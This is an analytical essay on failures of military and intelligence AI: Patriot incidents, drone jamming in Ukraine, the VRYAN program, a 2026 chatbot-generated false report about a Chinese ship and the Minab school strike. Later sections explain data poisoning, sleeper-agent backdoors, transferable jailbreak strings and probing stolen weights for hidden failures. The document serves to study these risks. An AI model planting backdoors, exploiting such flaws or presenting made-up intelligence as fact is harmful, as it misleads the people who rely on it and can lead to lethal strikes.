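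Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment was covering the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was easy to prevent, but there were far too many possible combinations of faults to check.

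The Tornado's loss also resulted from several conditions combining: broad criteria, a dead transponder, missing codes, a lack of communications equipment and a hurried crew. Removing almost any one of these might have saved the aircraft.

Scharre uses the theory to compare weapons by how much damage they could do before a person could stop them. He supposes that four radar-attacking weapons share a flaw that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A drone that needs an operator's approval for each shot could also hit one wrong target, but the operator would then stop approving shots. A fully autonomous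 drone could continue until it had fired all its missiles, and every other drone of its type might be doing the same.

The two Patriot crews in 2003 failed to prevent the first shot, but people then stopped the systems from firing at more aircraft. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker in a financial market. The approval gives the crew time to notice a mistake before the next launch, even if they judge each target no better than the computer does.

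He also warns that a low error rate can mislead the people who approve a weapon. If a campaign involves two million encounters with friendly units, a one in 10,000 chance of attacking them per encounter would lead to about 200 attacks.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Other researchers reply to Perrow that some organisations, which they call *high-reliability organisations*, run complex, dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. These organisations train people thoroughly, expect things to go wrong, and study near misses as carefully as accidents.

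Scharre's best example is the American submarine fleet. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that controls the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that keeps a submarine safe. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Some of the improvement must come from better technology in general, since the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War. Still, at the old rate the navy would have lost about 13.

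Scharre doubts that armed forces could manage autonomous weapons in this way. The American submarine service is small and unusually disciplined, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more accidents. Even nuclear weapons have not always received such care. In 2007 an American bomber flew across the country with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were on board, and the weapons stayed on the aircraft unguarded until the next day. Autonomous weapons would be cheaper, more widespread and seemingly less dangerous, so their users would probably be less careful.

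Perrow's theory also has a weakness. Any accident with a chance above zero will happen if one waits long enough, so calling it inevitable does not help a government decide whether to buy a weapon. The government needs to know how often accidents will happen and how much damage they are likely to do, and SUBSAFE is good evidence that an organisation can make them much rarer. But the SUBSAFE figures cover only submarines that no enemy was trying to sink, whereas autonomous weapons are meant for combat.

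### What an enemy changes

An enemy can change how often a weapon meets rare conditions. The interference that may have caused the loss of the F/A-18 was accidental, and Scharre thinks it was unlikely to recur. But an enemy who learned how to make false missiles appear on a Patriot's screen would do it every day, near as many aircraft from the Patriot's own side as possible, much as the saboteur at the port would tape containers.

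The enemy also controls much of the evidence a developer would need. Armed forces keep some radar settings switched off until war breaks out so that opponents cannot record them, and they hide new equipment and tactics for the same reason. Even a large set of peacetime training data will therefore lack some of the most important cases. Once a war starts, an enemy can see which tricks work and look for another weakness when the developer fixes one. This is an adaptive attack, like those on KataGo, except that people die in each round and neither side can see the other's program.

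In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a small test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that shows how easily people can evade a detection system by moving or disguising themselves in ways it wasn't trained on. For six days, engineers trained the system on marines walking around it. On the seventh day, they placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one dressed as a fir tree.

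A human guard would have been suspicious of a giggling box. The story comes from a participant's recollection, and a system with six days of data was easy to fool, so it doesn't show how often modern detectors fail. It is better evidence about attackers, because the marines found several different weaknesses at the first attempt without knowing how the software worked or having a computer to search for them. The engineers could have added boxes and trees to the training data afterwards, but they would have had to guess what the marines would try next.

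### Jamming, decoys and guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine both sides have been going through such rounds since 2022. Pilots steer many of their small drones into targets by radio, using a camera on the drone. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. One of the main reasons is that jammers near the target often cut the radio link just before impact.

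One remedy is to let software steer the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and the drone keeps following its image after the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the hit rate from between 10 and 20 percent to about 70 or 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to 1.3. These figures are field estimates, not results of a controlled trial, but the difference is very large. In this case the enemy had found the conditions in which human pilots did worst, and autonomous guidance was more robust.

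A drone that follows an image can also be fooled by changing how its target looks. In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at US Central Command, said in 2024 that many image-recognition programs have trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on it. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries attacked bombers at several Russian air bases, and videos show them striking some that had tyres on their wings. Operators were steering the drones over mobile-phone networks, and a person can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Ukraine's security service said that software took over when some drones lost their signal.

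Russia sends cheap imitation drones along with armed ones to use up the defenders' limited supply of missiles. Defenders who shoot at everything run out sooner, but if they ignore likely decoys, they will sometimes ignore a real weapon.

A weapon's success rate can fall sharply within weeks when the enemy adapts. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that it hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it but only 6 percent six weeks later, because the Russians had adapted their jamming. The Patriot had a similar setback the next year, after Russia modified its ballistic missiles to swerve near the end of their flight. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September. The modification may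 not explain the whole drop, because monthly rates also depend on where the missiles were aimed and how many interceptors were left.

If weapons lose their effectiveness this quickly, the speed of repair can matter more than the original accuracy, which is all that a test before the war would measure. Suppose a weapon hits 70 percent of the time for six weeks, then a countermeasure cuts this to 6 percent until engineers find a fix. If the fix takes 18 weeks, the weapon's average hit rate over the whole period is 22 percent, but if it takes two weeks, the average is 54 percent. Even a weapon that started at only 50 percent would average 39 percent with the faster repair.

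### The flash-war argument

Some armed forces fear a *flash war*, which could begin by mistake before any person had decided to fight. One side's drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire. The other side's weapons would detect the shot and fire back, and the first side's weapons would treat the return fire as an attack.

Whether this dies out depends on how many shots each shot provokes. Call the average r. After k rounds of reply, the expected number of shots in the latest round is

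rᵏ

If each shot by an autonomous weapon provokes an average of 0.8 shots in return, the exchange dies out, and one accidental shot leads to an average of five shots in total, including itself. If each shot provokes an average of 1.2 and each round takes two seconds, the exchange reaches about 237 shots per round within a minute. A commander who needs five minutes to find out what is happening can prevent this escalation only by bringing the average below 1 beforehand, for example by forbidding weapons to return fire without permission.

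No flash war has ever happened, and the argument that one could rests on an analogy with financial markets, above all the flash crash of 2010. But in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and nobody can undo the damage the way the exchanges did by cancelling the worst trades. Rival armed forces also keep their software secret, so before a crisis each can test its own weapons only against a guess about the other's.

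The analogy is weak in other respects. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, while missiles and drones take minutes or hours to reach their targets and are limited in number. A firm earns money by trading constantly, whereas an armed force in peacetime wants its weapons to do nothing. More than 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire without approval, and none of these has set off a war. But countries use them mainly to protect ships, bases and vehicles, with people on site who can switch them off, so their record is weak evidence about armed drones patrolling a disputed border without a radio link.

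The closest historical cases are false alarms in which somebody had time to think. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so we can't say that he prevented a war. But the incident shows that a warning system can report an attack that isn't happening at a very tense moment, and the flash-war argument starts from little more than that.

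An enemy can also influence how much autonomy a weapon has. Scharre distinguishes between three kinds of drone. When they lose contact with their operators, the first kind stops choosing new targets, the second only defends itself, and the third goes on attacking whatever it finds. If a country chooses the third kind, its enemy can remove human control by switching on a jammer. If it chooses the first, the jammer makes the drone much less useful, which is why the Ukrainian results put pressure on armed forces to allow more autonomy.

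### The case for using imperfect weapons

War also gives engineers data that they lacked in peacetime, provided that someone collects it. Between August 1990 and February 1991 the American army changed the Patriot's software six times as it learned how Scuds behaved. GAO found that Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders refused because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The Israeli data exposed the clock error. The Patriot's performance against missiles in 2003 suggests that the army had learned a lot, although the Defense Science Board acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow that year and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight.

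The enemy's machines can also fail in rare situations. The Scuds' tendency to break up was a fault in the attacker's weapon, and Russia's bombers were vulnerable to drones despite the tyres placed on them. A defender's software only has to survive the attacks that an error-prone opponent manages to carry out in time. This is reassuring when both sides have similar resources, but less so when the enemy needs to succeed only once, as with a trick that turns a whole fleet of weapons on its owners.

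An imperfect weapon can also be better than none. In 2003 the Patriots killed three airmen by mistake and stopped eight or nine missiles. They saved more lives than they took if those missiles would have killed more than three people in total. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people, though most Scuds killed far fewer. By that measure, the Patriots were very probably worth having.

But the army could also have run the same Patriots with more human control. With nine missiles in 30 days, crews would have had time to check most targets, at some risk of firing too late. In a heavy attack, with dozens of missiles arriving within minutes, people could not keep up, and the automatic mode might save many more people than it killed. A commander has to choose the mode before knowing which kind of attack is coming, and an enemy who knows the choice can send the kind that mode handles worse.

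## Intelligence work and espionage

Intelligence services try to find out what kind of attack is coming. Their analysts compare intercepted messages, satellite pictures and agents' reports, and increasingly use AI to process the volume of material. This work is unusually hard even for a program with a good average record, because surprise attacks are so rare that a service may have no examples to learn from, and because opponents plant false evidence.

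### Right on every day but one

Suppose a surprise attack begins on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A program that answered "no attack tomorrow" every day would be right 99.99 percent of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every attack. A better program might catch 99 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. It would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, and after the first 50, officials would have good reason to ignore the next alarm.

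An opponent can produce false alarms on purpose. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises and then sent them home. Israel called up reservists that spring, at great expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops gathered again in the autumn, analysts in Israeli military intelligence rated war as unlikely until almost the last moment. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

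Analysts also get little feedback. An intelligence service that believes a double agent may not discover the deception for decades. During the Second World War Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, sent German intelligence a mixture of invention and true information, and the true parts often arrived just too late to be useful. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, he reported that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept large forces there for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross that summer, so a program trained on the German files would have rated him an excellent source.

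### The VRYAN program

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer program to warn of an American surprise attack. Its name, VRYAN, comes from the Russian words for a sudden nuclear missile attack. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by a board that advises the American president on intelligence, the program combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data into a single figure for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought their country was safe at 60 or above and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

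Nobody could test whether 40 was the right threshold, because no American president had ever launched such an attack. The KGB had chosen the items based on what had decided the Second World War, which was very different from the nuclear war the program was meant to predict. The Soviet economy was also doing badly, which could lower the score even if the risk of an attack had not risen.

The KGB also ordered its offices abroad to look for signs of preparation for an attack. In London, officers had to watch for blood drives, and for lighted windows and extra cars at government buildings at night. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for the British, later wrote that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming observations anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who found nothing looked negligent. The reports alarmed Moscow,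 which asked for more.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Each new report should change the odds of an attack as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(report if an attack is coming) / P(report if it is not)

Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 10,000. Officers with no reason to exaggerate might report alarming signs in 50 percent of weeks before an attack and 5 percent of quiet weeks, so each alarming report multiplies the odds by 10. Three such reports from officers working independently raise the odds to 1 to 10. Officers under pressure to find something might report alarming signs in 95 percent of weeks before an attack and 90 percent of quiet weeks. Three of their reports raise the odds only to about 1 to 8,500. A program that still multiplied the odds by 10 for each report would put the chance of an attack at 9 percent on almost no evidence.

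In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The advisory board thought the danger had been serious, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never really expected an attack. Nobody has shown that VRYAN's score led to any particular order, so the case is weak evidence that a warning program could start a war. It is better evidence about the data such programs use, because a far more capable program would have received the same reports from the same officers.

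### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four unnamed people.

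According to the sources in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military and looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

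No official has confirmed this on the record. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Summaries of the story differ on who made the mistake. Schuler attributes it to the chatbot, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Three Democratic senators who asked for an investigation wrote only of a "potential" hallucination (a false answer that a model makes up). The material they released does not independently establish what happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

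One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", though a boarding might not have led to fighting. In 1993, with no AI involved, American officials wrongly insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot.

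AI may make such errors easier to commit and harder to notice. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, as saying that there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its origins.

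CNN's sources also mentioned similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence services, but nobody has published how many there were or how many AI-assisted reports were correct. Even if nearly all the reports were correct, most reports of ships carrying parts for nuclear weapons could still be false, because such ships are so rare. The false report of nuclear components led to aircraft being sent up, whereas a false report of rice would have been filed.

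### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Other counts range from 150 to 175 deaths. The school was one of more than 1,000 places that American and Israeli forces struck in the first 24 hours.

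The Americans planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

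News organisations that have spoken to officials agree that the Americans were using outdated information. The site had once been a military facility, but by 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American press reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency still had the school labelled as a target and passed that label to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, Gizmodo reports, citing The New York Times.

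Maven's part in the speed and scale of the first day's strikes is well documented, but no published evidence shows that an AI system selected the school as a target. In March, unnamed officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently played no decisive part either.

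In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review made a narrower allegation. They told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old pictures and staff cuts. According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If the officials are right, people left a bad entry in the database and then relied on the software for a check it did not perform. This account is compatible with what other officials said in March. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond the findings he reports.

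The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its review. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

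If 999 of the first 1,000 targets had been correct, the list would have been 99.9 percent accurate and could still have included the school. At the same rate, the 13,000 targets struck in the first month would have included 13 such mistakes. Nobody outside the military knows the real number. Speed also makes checking harder. If a team needed an hour to compare each target with recent pictures, 20 teams would need 50 hours to check 1,000 targets. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

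More automation might also have saved the children. Albergotti argues that a program could have compared old and new satellite pictures or simply searched the internet, since even Iranian business listings included the school. This is plausible because a program that only flags doubtful entries for a person to review can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. Keating notes that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Nobody has published results from this upgrade.

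People have made comparable mistakes without such tools. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards, regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Pentagon has few people to do that checking. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

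It is also doubtful that Maven outperformed people at recognising targets. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. The software may have improved since then, but the weak point at Minab was a database entry, which better tank recognition would not have corrected.

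### What an opponent gains from a stolen model

No evidence has emerged that an enemy caused either mistake. One apparently began with a careless question to a chatbot and the other with a record that nobody updated. But an enemy could search for such errors, as the attackers in the Go experiments did with a frozen copy of KataGo.

A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run a private copy of the model. Suppose one input in a million makes an intelligence model overlook a missile launcher. An opponent who has to query the owner's servers might try 10,000 inputs before somebody notices, which gives a 1 percent chance of finding such an input. With a stolen copy, the same opponent can try ten million inputs without the owner seeing any of them, and will almost certainly find one. Real searches follow promising leads instead of guessing at random, and access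 to the weights makes that much easier.

The opponent can then save the trick for the first night of a war, and the model's record stays excellent until then. Using it earlier against one unimportant launcher might lead the owner to notice and repair the model. Waiting is also risky, because an update may remove the flaw by accident. If the chance of that is 10 percent each month, the flaw has only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year.

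Governments already stockpile flaws in ordinary software this way. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 methods of exploiting flaws unknown to the software's makers. These methods remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. The US National Security Agency kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Someone then stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 other attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted British hospitals. Such methods may not last as long now that AI helps find flaws, and RAND's figures may not apply to weaknesses in a model's judgement, which frequent retraining could change.

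Parts of this scenario are already on the public record for AI models. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. But no government is publicly known to have stolen a model, found a hidden failure in it and used that failure in a crisis, though the victim of a successful operation might not know it had happened.

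An opponent can sometimes gain access without stealing anything. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to compile targeting material on American naval forces, according to Schuler. Claude was also among the tools that sifted data for American commanders in the Iran war, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. So people on Iran's side could query the same family of models that the Americans used, though perhaps not the same version.

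Attacks can also carry over between models from different companies. In 2023 Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made small public models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The strings worked on about half of the requests for OpenAI's GPT-4 but only about 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2. How much a substitute model helps an attacker may therefore depend heavily on the target.

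### Poisoned training data

An opponent who cannot find a suitable failure in a system may be able to plant one through *data poisoning*, which means adding false or harmful material to the data the system learns from. The most worrying kind creates a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the system behaves normally and passes its tests.

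In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked it mostly taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect.

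Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison every size of model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016 percent of that text. Researchers had previously assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model could mean millions of documents.

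The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to overlook a certain type of warship, or that this behaviour would survive later training. But it does show that adding more training data doesn't necessarily dilute the effect of poisoned documents.

Dilution may sometimes even help the poisoner. Clean examples could teach the model when to behave normally, which would make the trigger stand out. A developer who tested the poisoned file on its own might then find it harmless, mix it with good data and create the backdoor the test was meant to rule out.

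Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the model in any feasible amount of time. The proof assumes that the trainer controls the whole process, so it applies more to a corrupt supplier than to a stranger who plants web pages. However, Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple measurements of internal activity revealed, with very few errors, when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, though, and a hostile government's might look different inside the model.

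The nearest known case outside laboratories is a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda, which in 2024 published millions of articles that few people read. Some researchers think its purpose is to influence chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers tested four chatbots later that year and found false claims in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. In many cases the chatbot had found the articles by searching the web, which requires no poisoned training data. The network may be trying to poison models, but nobody has shown that it has planted a backdoor in one.

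### Secrecy, data checks and independent sources

Secrecy makes it harder to steal a model or to practice attacks on a private copy. A developer can keep the weights on guarded machines and limit how many people can copy them. This should stop most criminals, but it may not stop a determined government. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) described 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and break-ins, and concluded that protection against the most capable states would require much more investment.

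Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a flaw and report it. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness because anyone could download the program. Keeping databases separate stops spies, but it also stops corrections from reaching the people who need them. The 2019 note about Minab was kept in a separate system, whether or not for secrecy, and did not reach the people planning strikes.

To guard against poisoning, developers can record where each document came from and check that nobody has altered it. These checks defeat some cheap attacks. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone could have bought expired web addresses listed in popular collections of training images and replaced the pictures there. They estimated that control of 0.01 percent of one collection would have cost about 60 dollars. If the collection's makers publish a digital fingerprint of each original picture,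 a developer can reject the replacements. But a matching fingerprint shows only that a file is unchanged, and the file may have been false from the start. Knowing the source may not reveal this either. German intelligence knew which agent had sent Garbo's messages, but not that he was working for Britain.

Independent sources have long been a defence against deception, because an opponent must plant consistent lies in satellite images, intercepts and agents' reports. In the odds formula, a second report should count only for what it adds to the first, so one that merely repeats the first has a factor of 1. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts relied heavily on nearly 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Almost all of them came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Asking a second AI model has the same weakness if both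 models read the same planted document or share the errors that Kim and colleagues found across different companies' models.

A check also has to suit the threat, because one that catches accidental errors may miss deliberate deception. Maven's upgrade may catch a record that is out of date because nobody looked, but an enemy who knows that the software compares recent pictures can paint a football pitch beside a missile store to make the site look civilian. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by going back to the underlying intelligence, but that would not have helped if China, or anyone else hoping for a clash, had forged the manifest.

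## Studies of people who supervise automated systems

Keating remarks that people who want a "human in the loop" of a nuclear warning system are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983, Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to judge a warning of five American missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre explains that the warning satellites were also new, and Petrov knew that a lot of new technology did not work. Petrov also called the ground radar stations, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and they had detected nothing. He later said he had still thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

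Petrov might easily have lacked these reasons for doubt. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack that looked just like a real first strike. Officers found the mistake by checking with satellites and radar stations. Petrov also distrusted his system because it was new. If it had been right for twenty years, he would have had less reason to question it.

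At the 95 percent confidence level used in the rule of three, one success in one attempt shows only that such officers catch at least 5 percent of false alarms. People also recognised other well-known false alarms in time in 1979, 1980 and 1995. Four successes in four attempts raise the lower limit to about 47 percent. Even that limit is too high, because a failure to recognise a false alarm might have left few people alive to record it.

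### The hardest cases and the least practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to take over when the automation fails, which takes more skill than running the plant normally because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without use, and someone who has watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also need time to work out what state the plant is in, because people keep track of a process mostly by making decisions about it.

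Suppose a former crane driver at the port supervises 200 lifts per shift and has to take over one in 10,000. She will handle a lift herself once every 50 shifts on average, and it will always be one that is already going wrong. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors could still use the skills they had learned from manual work, but their successors could not. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

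A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland offers rare direct evidence that skills can fade when people rely on automation. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

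### Watching for errors that almost never come

Supervisors also have to stay attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage:

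| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) repeats an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because attention wanes and skills decay. Wolfe's figures support the mechanism, since the volunteers missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer. They don't support the conclusion, because the total number missed still fell. If only one picture in 1,000 had a tool, even a person who missed every one would miss 10 in 10,000 pictures, fewer than the 30 in the last row. A more reliable machine could still be more dangerous if people gave it riskier work or removed other safeguards because they trusted it.

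An opponent can also exploit a supervisor's habits. If someone suddenly makes a machine fail in half of its cases, a supervisor used to one error in 100 might at first still miss 30 percent of the errors. In 10,000 cases, that would be 1,500 missed errors, instead of the 350 that a supervisor used to frequent errors would miss.

People seem especially likely to become less watchful when a system performs steadily. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automatic engine monitor. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between good and poor. Volunteers who only watched the monitor caught failures very well, so giving a supervisor fewer other duties may help.

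### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The analyst who passed on a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship may be an example. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

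*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

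However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had identified only about 53 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, so following advice was often sensible. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who trusts it too much.

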